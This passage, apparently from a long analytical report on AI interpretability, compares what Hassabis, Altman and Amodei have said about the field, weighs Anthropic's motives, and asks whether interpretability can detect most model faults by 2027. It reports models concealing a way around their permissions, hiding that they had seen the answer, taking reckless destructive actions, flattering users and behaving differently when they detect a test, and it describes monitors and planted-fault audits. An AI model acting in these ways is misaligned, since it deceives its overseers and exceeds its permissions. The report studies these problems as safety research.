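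Hassabis brought up interpretability without being asked about it. ChainCatcher's English text reads like a translation back from Chinese, so his exact words are uncertain, but it is clear enough where the remark came in the conversation. He spent one paragraph on it, then moved on to simulations of economies and other complex systems, which he said excited him most, and the interviewer continued with that topic.

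The comparison with thermodynamics is not very reassuring, because engineers built and sold steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory behind them. In the same interview, Hassabis predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that can match all the mental abilities of the human brain, would arrive by 2030, but he gave no date for the science that would explain it. If that science lags behind AI systems as thermodynamics lagged behind the steam engine, it will come too late to be used to check the first AGI. Amodei worries about this and calls it a race.

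### What Hassabis says about safety

In 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis how likely it was that humanity would destroy itself. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis refused to give a number, but called the probability "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He wanted researchers to define the risks more precisely and address them, with perhaps ten times the current effort.

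Fridman then asked Hassabis whether he worried more about people who abuse AI or about AI systems that secretly get better at deception. Hassabis considered both equally important. He talked about keeping powerful systems away from bad actors, guardrails to keep autonomous systems under control, and basic standards that China and the United States might agree on. He did not mention looking inside the models, though that would have been a natural answer to the question about deception.

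Elsewhere in the conversation, Hassabis judged AI systems by what they produce. When Fridman asked how far Veo 3, Google's video model, understands the world, he said its ability to predict the next frames coherently was a form of understanding. To establish that a system had reached AGI, he proposed testing it on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. These are sensible tests of ability but weaker tests of honesty, because a system may behave well for the experts if it recognises that they are testing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic's evaluators were testing it.

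He approached consciousness in a similar way. He told Fridman that people have two reasons to believe that others are conscious: others behave as they do and have the same kind of brain. Only the first reason could apply to an AI system running on silicon. He thought that people might eventually connect their brains to computers and feel for themselves what it is like to compute on silicon, but that until then nobody could know how such a system felt. He did not discuss Amodei's idea of comparing the computations inside an AI system with those in an animal's brain.

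Hassabis nevertheless has a strong reason of his own to want interpretability. He told Fridman that he had always imagined building an intelligent machine and comparing it with the human mind to discover what, if anything, is special about people. Researchers can compare what the two can do by testing them, but to compare how they do it, they would need to know how both work, and at present nobody understands either.

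By the time of his Stanford talk, which McDowell published in June 2026, Hassabis was openly worried about the speed of AI progress. He said that even the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of checks for AI, partly because "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it". This resembles the race Amodei describes between interpretability and model intelligence, although "understanding" could also include the effects of AI on society. Hassabis never mentions interpretability in the talk. He proposes cooperation between the leading laboratories and "smart regulation" that can adapt as quickly as the technology changes.

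He also told the Stanford audience that, given the choice, he would have built AGI in a research institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists would criticise each other's ideas and make sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years, but that society could have benefited in the meantime from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei, by comparison, hoped to use a lead of one or two years for safety. Hassabis described the CERN approach as a lost opportunity and blamed the competition that followed the success of chatbots.

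Press coverage makes interpretability even less visible. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports remarks Hassabis made to *Wired*, and the rest of its headline is about colonising the galaxy and his opposition to robot nurses. A reader who knows Hassabis only from such headlines would have little reason to associate him with research into how models work internally.

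### Altman in Geneva

Altman discussed interpretability on 30 May 2024, eleven months before Amodei's essay, in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of the magazine *The Atlantic*. He spoke by video link to AI for Good, a summit in Geneva held by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson raised the subject by recalling that Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, had asked Altman in 2023 whether anything could make him much less concerned about the dangers of AI. In Thompson's paraphrase, Altman had answered that it would help to understand what was happening behind the scenes, even in one neuron. Thompson took this to mean that Altman wanted a model that would teach chemistry but not how to make a chemical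 weapon, with that limit built "in the guts" of the model and not only at the interface. He asked whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

"We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman replied. Several lines of research excited him, but none was close to solving the problem. He expected safety to need a package of measures, which could include interpretability because it might help companies "make and verify safety claims". This is close to Amodei's later idea of interpretability as an independent check on training, although Altman did not say how such a check would work. He also did not address Thompson's example of chemical weapons.

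Digital Watch used software to produce the transcript and warns that it may contain errors, but news reports give the same sentence. One of them, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, cites the *Observer* and presents the remark as an embarrassing failure to explain how OpenAI's technology works. It also treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. In the transcript, Altman appears to be candidly answering a narrower question about whether researchers can find and control particular knowledge inside a model, which no company could do reliably in 2024.

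Thompson then asked the obvious follow-up question. If OpenAI did not understand what was happening inside its models, wasn't that a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones? Altman answered with an analogy:

- Nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron.
- People nevertheless know that he can follow rules, and they can ask him to explain why he thinks something.
- In the same way, developers can understand an AI system by means other than its neurons, and the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

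The argument is right that people rely on many things whose workings they do not understand, including each other, and that a long record of good behaviour is real evidence. But people know a great deal about other human beings from experience and shared biology, and little of this carries over to a language model. The argument's second step is weaker still, because a model can misdescribe its own reasoning, as Claude did with its sum. People do this too, so the analogy gives no reason to trust a model's explanation of itself.

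His claim about well-characterised behaviour was about the models of 2024. OpenAI's later systems act for much longer without supervision, and good behaviour in conversation gave the company no warning that its agents would attack Hugging Face in 2026.

The analogy also shows that Altman's alternative to interpretability was asking a system to explain itself, which is more like reading a model's written reasoning than studying its activations. He cannot have meant chain-of-thought monitoring in its current form, because OpenAI released o1, its first model to write out long reasoning before answering, only later that year. In Geneva he used "interpretability" in its usual technical sense and contrasted it with other ways of understanding a system.

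Thompson also asked whether there had been any real breakthroughs in the field. Altman mentioned Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic had released the same month.

Altman discussed interpretability readily when asked about it, but he did not bring it up again when Thompson asked him to reassure the audience about OpenAI's commitment to safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder closely associated with safety, and Jan Leike, a leader of the safety work, had just left the company, and Leike had moved to Anthropic. Altman pointed to alignment research, safety systems, monitoring and OpenAI's recent action against influence operations.

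### How the statements compare

Amodei wrote an essay about interpretability and set a goal and a year for it. Neither Hassabis nor Altman did anything comparable. Their statements are listed below, most substantial first.

| Person | Date | Occasion | What he said about interpretability | Goal or date attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | April 2026 | Interview at AI Ascent, San Francisco | The study of AI systems will become a science of its own, and mechanistic interpretability is only the start | None |
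| Hassabis | Early 2024 | Interview with Patel | "Virtual brain analytics" needs much more research, and neuroscience can help | None |
| Altman | 30 May 2024 | AI for Good, Geneva | Nobody has solved it; it can be part of a package for checking safety claims | None |
| Altman | 2023 | Interview with Collison, as Thompson recalled it | Understanding the inside of a model would make him less concerned | None |
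| Hassabis | June 2026 (published) | Talk at Stanford | No mention; progress is running ahead of understanding | – |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Interview with Fridman | No mention in the discussions of AI risk, tests for AGI or consciousness | – |

Hassabis ranks above Altman because he discussed the subject twice, two years apart, and raised it himself the second time. He was also more specific about methods. Altman was more specific about its purpose, since he connected it with verifying safety claims, while Hassabis described it mostly as a way to gain knowledge. The ranking rests on very few statements, and Altman's are more than two years old.

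Altman's remarks and the first of Hassabis's came well before Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, so Amodei did not introduce his rivals to the subject. Hassabis's interest may also come from his own career, and his company employs Neel Nanda, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. Both men treat interpretability as a promising field, but when they gave an example of good work, each chose work by Anthropic or one of its co-founders.

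Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, an American start-up that sells interpretability, argues for it as forcefully as Amodei does. According to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary of an interview with Ho, interpretability should be core infrastructure for AI rather than an afterthought. Developers could use it to choose training data, find faults, check safety and adapt a model to a customer's needs, which would turn AI development from "witchcraft" into deliberate engineering. Ho also expects people to use it to find and remove political bias in models trained abroad.

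Only part of Ho's case concerns safety. In Geneva, Thompson asked Altman about a proposal that companies should spend as much on safety as on making models more powerful. Altman objected that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. He compared them to work on an aircraft, much of which serves both to get passengers to their destination and to keep them alive. Interpretability as Ho describes it is a good example, since the same tool might find a dangerous tendency or an ordinary bug. However, Ho's company depends on demand for interpretability, so his enthusiasm is poor evidence of what the heads of companies that build large models think.

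It is harder to say whether this is an American habit. Hassabis is a Briton who runs a London-based company, and his remarks seem to owe more to neuroscience than to Google's American ownership. Altman, the clearest American case besides Amodei, was answering questions. Elon Musk of xAI, Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also speak often in public, but what Hassabis and Altman say is no evidence about these executives. Until somebody examines their interviews in the same way, the claim that American AI chief executives as a group promote interpretability rests mainly on Amodei, with limited support from Hassabis and less from Altman.

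## Why do these executives talk about interpretability?

Amodei has talked about interpretability far more than Hassabis or Altman, so the question of motive mostly concerns him and his company. At least five explanations are plausible, and they are compatible, since a person can believe in a field, profit from it and want to hire people for it. But they lead to different expectations about when an executive would raise the subject, with whom, and how much the company would spend on it.

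| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Conviction: the founders believe that developers need to understand their models | Anthropic pays for the research before it earns money or attracts attention |
| Reassurance: interpretability answers the complaint that nobody understands AI, and companies can keep building | Executives bring it up when critics complain, and rely on it most while they reject a slowdown |
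| Policy: it supports the disclosure rules that Anthropic wants | Amodei mentions it to governments, and keeps doing so as his proposals develop |
| Commerce: it helps Anthropic sell Claude or raise money | Products, investments, and mentions to customers and investors |
| Recruitment: it attracts scientists | Appeals to researchers in a field that has too few of them |

### Conviction and company history

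The best evidence that conviction is a motive is that Anthropic started interpretability research early. Amodei writes that the founders decided to make mechanistic interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction". According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), the stated purpose of the company's first $124 million, raised in May 2021, was to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, it raised another $580 million, partly for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models. It released Claude in March 2023, so it was paying for this research about two years before it had a product to advertise.

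Olah's interest goes back further. *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how he joined Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and helped build tools for visualising what happens inside neural networks, when most researchers were trying to make AI more powerful. From 2018 to 2020 he led OpenAI's interpretability team. That team studied CLIP, a model that connects text with images, and found neurons that responded to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and written words. Olah did not take up the subject to promote Anthropic, which did not exist yet. This is stronger evidence about his motives than about Amodei's, although Amodei founded the company with him and kept his team going.

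Olah is now one of Anthropic's public faces. On 25 May 2026 he spoke at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he said his team keeps finding things inside models that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that function like joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what these meant. He described the findings as a reason for the Church to help people judge what these systems are, and did not present interpretability as a way to make AI safe. He had been more hopeful in 2024, when he told *Time* that researchers who really understood the models might be able to say whether they were safe or "just appear safe".

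Company founders rarely tell the Pope that their products unsettle them. But saying so also makes the product sound extraordinary, so it is hard to say whether the remark helps or hurts Anthropic commercially.

Amodei has cited interpretability as evidence that Anthropic is sincere about its mission. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, the council's president, Michael Froman, asked him to answer a cynic who would say that the mission was "all marketing". According to CFR's transcript, Amodei's first example was interpretability. He said Anthropic had kept a team working on it for about four years, despite fierce competition and the work's lack of commercial value, and had published all of the work so that others could benefit.

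This is a good argument about 2021 to 2024, because paying for research that earns nothing is more persuasive than praising it. However, Amodei added that he now saw a distant prospect of some commercial value, and a few weeks later he announced that Anthropic would look for it. As interpretability becomes more commercially useful, Anthropic's spending on it shows less about the company's motives.

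### Reassurance without a halt

AI companies sell products whose workings they cannot explain, and critics regularly ask why this is allowed. A company could stop selling, argue that its models' good behaviour is enough, or promise to understand the models later. Interpretability makes that last promise credible. The 2025 essay, which starts from the view that nobody can stop the technology, fits this explanation fairly well.

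But Amodei raises the complaint himself, writing that people outside the field are right to be concerned and that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". An executive who mainly wanted to calm the public would probably have left that out. Interpretability research could also uncover the evidence of danger that he thought might justify a slowdown, so it would be a risky choice for someone who only wanted to avoid one.

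If he had valued interpretability mainly as a substitute for slowing down, he would have had less use for it after he changed his mind in September 2026 and called for a slower pace. He still included it among the uses of the extra time, which counts against reassurance as the whole explanation. But interpretability was most prominent in his writing when he considered a slowdown nearly impossible, which fits that explanation.

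Altman's interview in Geneva is a clearer test because Thompson put exactly this complaint to him. Altman did not promise that OpenAI would one day understand its models. At least in that interview, he spoke about interpretability more to admit a weakness than to reassure.

Anthropic's own staff also reassure customers without mentioning interpretability. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint in May 2026, attended the company's developer conference in London. A developer from a large Wall Street bank worried that more independent AI tools would make it harder to tell who was accountable for a mistake. The columnist put this to Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. She replied that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the company had more of a problem explaining how it builds security into the product.

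Other developers there said the tool felt increasingly like a black box. A year earlier, Claude Code had shown a running text account of each step, which it now hides unless the user looks for it. The system writes that account itself, so hiding it is no evidence that Anthropic has neglected interpretability. But customers can come to understand less of what their AI tools are doing while the laboratory that makes them understands more.

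### Disclosure rules

The disclosure rules that Amodei requested in the 2025 essay would require little extra from Anthropic, since it already published its interpretability research, and would draw attention to a subject in which it was strong. He may therefore have proposed them out of both self-interest and concern for the public interest.

The order of events suggests that the policies came before the interpretability argument for them. Amodei mentions that Anthropic had already proposed disclosure rules to a California task force on advanced AI. His argument for export controls also didn't depend on interpretability. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that as algorithms improve, the same money buys a better model, so it matters more to keep advanced chips from a rival. In the essay a few weeks later, he added that a lead over China would give interpretability time to mature.

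Policy was probably not the main reason for the talk, because he left interpretability out of his June 2026 essay, even though his proposals had become more ambitious and now included mandatory testing. Interpretability seems to have been a useful extra argument for policies he already favoured, and he stopped using it when he had other arguments.

### The commercial passage

Amodei states the commercial motive in the same paragraph as his appeal to Google DeepMind and OpenAI to do more. He writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers particularly value explanations for decisions. He then says competitors who do not want this should invest more in interpretability too.

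The passage is partly meant to push rivals to do more interpretability research. If Amodei cared only about keeping Anthropic's advantage, he would be unlikely to tell them how to remove it. But he could expect to benefit either way, because Anthropic would be ahead if they ignored him, and the research he thought necessary would grow if they followed his advice.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. On 17 April 2025, a week before the essay, Goodfire, a start-up run by Eric Ho, announced that it had raised $50 million. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as one of several others. In a statement for the announcement, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can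 understand and steer. Goodfire's product, Ember, lets customers access features inside a model to adjust its behaviour.

Anthropic's share of Goodfire's $50 million Series A is uncertain. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts it at $1 million and says the money came through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund that Anthropic and Menlo launched together. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) says instead that the Anthology Fund backed Goodfire in an earlier round and that Anthropic joined this one with its "first direct investment into another company". Menlo led the round and helps run the fund, so it should know where the money came from, but it gives no amount for Anthropic. The $1 million figure therefore depends on AIM Research, which may have confused the two investments.

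If the figure is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the round. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, or about $13 million a day. At that rate, the investment equalled less than two hours of spending. The sum was modest even for a young company, and it seems more like a gesture of support or a way to stay close to promising researchers than a large commercial bet.

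Amodei also used the plural, "startups", but if Goodfire was Anthropic's first direct investment, the company is unlikely to have made several by a week later, unless he was counting the Anthology Fund or describing a plan. In February 2026 Goodfire raised a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors, though its list ends with "and others". By then private investors had put far more into Goodfire than Anthropic's reported $1 million, so some people with money at stake think interpretability will sell.

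In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from July 2025, Ho describes what customers might buy. He expects doctors and financial firms to need tools that trace how a model reached an answer, but he says only that this "may be key" to using AI in those fields in the future. He sees a more immediate use in finding faults. In April 2025, a version of ChatGPT flattered users to an extreme degree. Expert testers had told OpenAI before release that its behaviour felt "off", and Ho argues that tools for looking inside the model might have let them turn that feeling into a specific finding. Goodfire's main example of a working application comes from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation that used Goodfire's tools to extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

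Claude's commercial success can't owe much to explanations of its decisions. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. In 2025, the best method Anthropic's researchers had still failed to give satisfying insight on most sentences, so the company could not have been selling reliable explanations during most of this growth.

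Interpretability could help Anthropic commercially by building trust. Kahn writes that the company's focus on safety has won it business customers, because many of the steps it took to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and easier to control. He does not single out interpretability, but a buyer who hears that Anthropic looks inside its models may well trust the company more, whether or not its methods work well.

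Anthropic also mentions interpretability to investors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* reports that when Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it said it would deepen its research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment. On 28 May 2026, three days after Olah's speech at the Vatican, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion and listed "safety and interpretability research" ahead of computing among the uses of the money. Neither statement gave a sum for the research, and the order of the list does not show how the money will be divided. But Anthropic would not keep mentioning interpretability to investors if it thought the subject put them off.

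### Recruitment

Amodei also uses the 2025 essay to recruit. Besides appealing to neuroscientists, he calls it an ideal time to join the field and says that Anthropic's interpretability team has open positions for research scientists and engineers. The essay's history of the field, which covers superposition and sparse autoencoders, is much more detailed than a politician or a bank manager would need, but about right for a scientist considering a move into the field.

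He had good reason to recruit publicly because the field was small. Ho guessed in July 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. If that is roughly right, an essay that persuaded 20 scientists to switch to interpretability would have enlarged the field by at least 13%.

Recruitment does not explain why Amodei brought up interpretability with a foreign-policy audience, or why Olah told cardinals about his team. It also fits poorly with Amodei's appeals to universities and rival companies, and with Anthropic's investment in a start-up that hires from the same small pool of researchers. These actions make more sense if Amodei wanted the field to grow, wherever its researchers worked.

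The field is small enough that its public advocates are often connected. Amodei thanks Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, for comments on his draft. The essay appeared a week after Goodfire announced Anthropic's investment. Ho thanks Olah for comments on his own essay. These connections are not improper, but when the advocates agree that interpretability is important, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

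### The charge of marketing

In January 2026, Kahn gave the best-known sceptical reading in *Fortune*, calling Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and a call to action. He pointed to how often Amodei mentions the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Amodei presents it as a protection against several dangers, but it also distinguishes Claude from its competitors. Kahn did not call Amodei insincere, but said that the remedies Amodei believes in happen to match the way Anthropic already presents itself to customers.

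Kahn was writing about safety in general and did not mention interpretability, but the same reasoning applies to it. It applies perhaps more strongly to the 2025 essay, in which Amodei asked the world to value a kind of research that his own company was known for. The Bloomberg columnist's criticism is harsher, calling Anthropic "a walking contradiction" because it advertises itself as the safest AI company while racing to build ever more powerful systems.

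Olah said something close to this at the Vatican. He told the audience that every leading laboratory, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that even sincere people will always be influenced by them. He mentioned commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics outside the companies. His own incentives are large. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he is worth just under $8 billion. If Olah is right, Amodei could be sincere and still overrate research that helps his company.

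It is more useful to look at cases where belief and interest would lead a company to say different things. One is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its readers are investors, so a company that used safety mainly to raise money might be expected to emphasise it there. But Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

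His reading is evidence against the idea that safety talk is designed for shareholders. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic means what it says, since it suggests the company adjusts the strength of its message to its audience. The Indian Express describes the same document somewhat differently, reporting that Anthropic warns its technology could threaten humanity's existence and discloses that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Such a delay costs money, so it is better evidence of conviction than the warnings are.

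### Talk and resources

Spending would be the most direct test of whether these executives mean what they say about interpretability. Anthropic does well on published research, with a major interpretability study every year from 2022 to 2025, beginning with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Olah still leads that research. Anthropic talks about interpretability more than the other companies do, but it had also worked on it for years before its chief executive wrote an essay about it.

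Google DeepMind and OpenAI both lost founders of their interpretability teams. Olah left OpenAI in 2020. By April 2025, Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI team with him, and McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's, were both working at Goodfire. Menlo gives these details in an announcement promoting its investment, but Fast Company reports the same histories. The departures do not mean that the teams closed or shrank. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that both companies had "some interpretability efforts", and researchers leave large companies for start-ups for many reasons, including money and freedom. But the departures do show that several of the field's pioneers thought they could pursue it better elsewhere.

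Headcounts and computing budgets would be better measures. Amodei urged the other two companies to allocate more resources without saying how much Anthropic allocates, so readers of his essay cannot tell whether he was asking them to match a large effort or a small one. Ho's estimate does not divide the researchers by company either, but if there were fewer than 150 in the world in mid-2025, spread over several companies and academic groups, even the largest team was well below that number. Anthropic's computing costs, meanwhile, rose to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Interpretability can be a small part of what a company does even if it is central to how the company describes itself.

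### What the evidence can separate

Commercial motives cannot explain why Anthropic began this research, since the company had nothing to sell and the methods barely worked. Conviction explains it much better. Of the five motives, policy is the weakest candidate for the main one, because Amodei held the same policy positions before he linked them to interpretability and later stopped making the link. Recruitment explains much of the form of the 2025 essay but little of what he and Olah have said elsewhere.

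The burst of talk in the spring of 2025 is harder to explain. Within about two months, Anthropic mentioned interpretability to investors and invested in Goodfire, and Amodei used interpretability to defend the company's mission and published the essay. The commercial value of interpretability was becoming clear, which would explain the timing. But Anthropic had also just published its research on circuits, and Amodei says these results convinced him that the field was close to a breakthrough. Scientific excitement would explain the timing equally well.

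It is also hard to tell whether an executive talks about interpretability out of conviction or to reassure people while the research produces mostly good news for the company. If a scan found a serious fault in a model that was otherwise ready for release, an executive who mainly wanted to reassure people would be tempted to release the model and keep the finding quiet, while one who believed in the test would delay the release and publish the reason. A similar test of the commercial motive would be whether Anthropic keeps publishing the research if it becomes valuable enough to be worth hiding.

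Hassabis's background in neuroscience and his praise for a competitor's research suggest that he talks about interpretability more out of curiosity than commercial interest. Altman has said too little about the subject for anyone to infer a motive.

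## Can it reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027?

In 2026 interpretability helped Anthropic find faults in its models before release, including some that were not apparent from what the models wrote. But Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of how many faults its methods miss, and without one nobody can say whether they catch most problems. The clearest successes involve faults that researchers had planted. On many practical tasks, simpler methods have done as well as interpretability or better.

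### Faults planted on purpose

In April 2025, Amodei described an auditing exercise in which more than one team found a fault that colleagues at Anthropic had planted in a model. He presented it as practical experience and said researchers still needed to scale up the methods.

He does not say how many teams took part or how many failed, so his account gives no success rate. It is also unclear how much interpretability helped, because a team might find a planted fault by questioning the model or by searching its training data for examples. A direct test would be to give the same faulty model to investigators with interpretability tools and to investigators without them.

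Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made a comparison of this kind, with AI agents as the investigators. Their tool translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study, which the researchers train further for separate jobs. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a set of activations *h* and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers:

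$$h \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbaliser}}\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \hat{h} \approx h$$

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction *ĥ* is close to *h*. Vague descriptions make *h* harder to reconstruct, and the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they began to include a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. On a benchmark that required agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which outside auditors may not have access to.

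The descriptions can be false, however. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a misleading phrase can survive if both copies use it as a code for the same pattern of activity. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can be false and depend on which layer the researcher examines. It recommends that auditors confirm repeated themes by other means before treating them as findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods, but such checks take time, which limits how many warnings an audit can follow up.

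### Models that recognise a test

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after researchers suppressed its evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that somebody was testing it. This result is the best argument for looking inside models. Plain steering worked better in that experiment than more complex techniques, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

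Anthropic ran tests of the same kind on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its system card for that model also has a section on measuring awareness that the model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the card, reports that internal analysis found signs of it in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A transcript contains many turns, and the notes also give the rates per turn:

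| What the researchers found in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs, nothing in the text | 6.5% |
| Mentioned in the text, no clear internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs of test awareness appeared in 6.8% of turns, and in more than nine-tenths of those the model's text showed no sign of it. The table also allows a rare check on the internal method. The model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of turns, and the internal analysis clearly agreed in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. Some of the mentions may have been misreadings of the text, and the method may work better on awareness that the model doesn't state. Still, a detector that misses most of the openly stated cases may also miss many of the unstated ones.

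According to the notes, Anthropic judged the rate low enough, together with other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". A reader who gives more weight to the missed cases could reasonably be less confident.

Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test works. To the researchers' surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful. If this holds more widely, a developer who detects awareness learns that a test result may be wrong, but not in which direction. To find out, researchers have to suppress the awareness, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

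### What the audits found before release

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used the tool that turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it helped diagnose safety-relevant behaviour and revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders among other methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the unofficial notes, researchers trained one on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, then calculated which features most influenced what the model wrote. The features included ones for strategic manipulation, getting past security, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that periodically sampled text from the later stages of training and used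 such features to look for deception, distress, and attempts to cheat on tasks.

Software can check a few hundred features across thousands of transcripts, whereas tracing the circuit behind a single short sentence took hours of human effort in 2025. But the software can only look for features that researchers have already found and labelled. Monitoring during training also raises Amodei's worry that repeated scanning can make the test less reliable.

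The card also describes one case in which Mythos Preview concealed a way around its permissions and another in which it concealed that it had seen the correct answer to its task. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

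This is useful to know because a model that deletes files after misreading an instruction needs a different fix from one that deletes them despite registering the act as forbidden. But anyone watching could have seen the reckless actions, so interpretability explained a problem that ordinary testing could detect, while the 2027 goal is about detection. A model's unstated recognition that it was being tested is the only clear case where looking inside a model revealed something its text did not.

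Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. A pervasive fault appears across many situations, while a context-dependent one appears only in some. Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training that deliberately tries to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent faults are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

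A company that could reliably detect most problems in its models would need fewer indirect arguments about their risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from its later model Mythos 5.2 is still low. But he says that marginal judgements about its risk categories depend on "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by impression.

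### Unspoken words inside the model

Anthropic's most ambitious interpretability research of 2026 concerned reasoning that a model does not write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, takes its name from a theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes without our awareness, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that the other processes can read. Anthropic's researchers looked for something with the same function in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences.

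Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much a small change at one layer, *ℓ*, would alter the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token. The researchers averaged these rates over positions in the text and over a thousand sample texts:

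$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

In this formula, *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activations at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *t′* is *t* or a later position. To read the activations, a researcher multiplies them by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and converts the result into a ranked list of words, with the same final step the model uses to pick its next token. Averaging matters because a word may become likely in any one text for reasons specific to that text.

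The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". When the model read search results that contained planted instructions, the lens showed that it had registered the trick. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still speak fluently and make routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. As an example of the workspace's flexibility, Anthropic says that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

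Three of the safety results bear on the 2027 goal:

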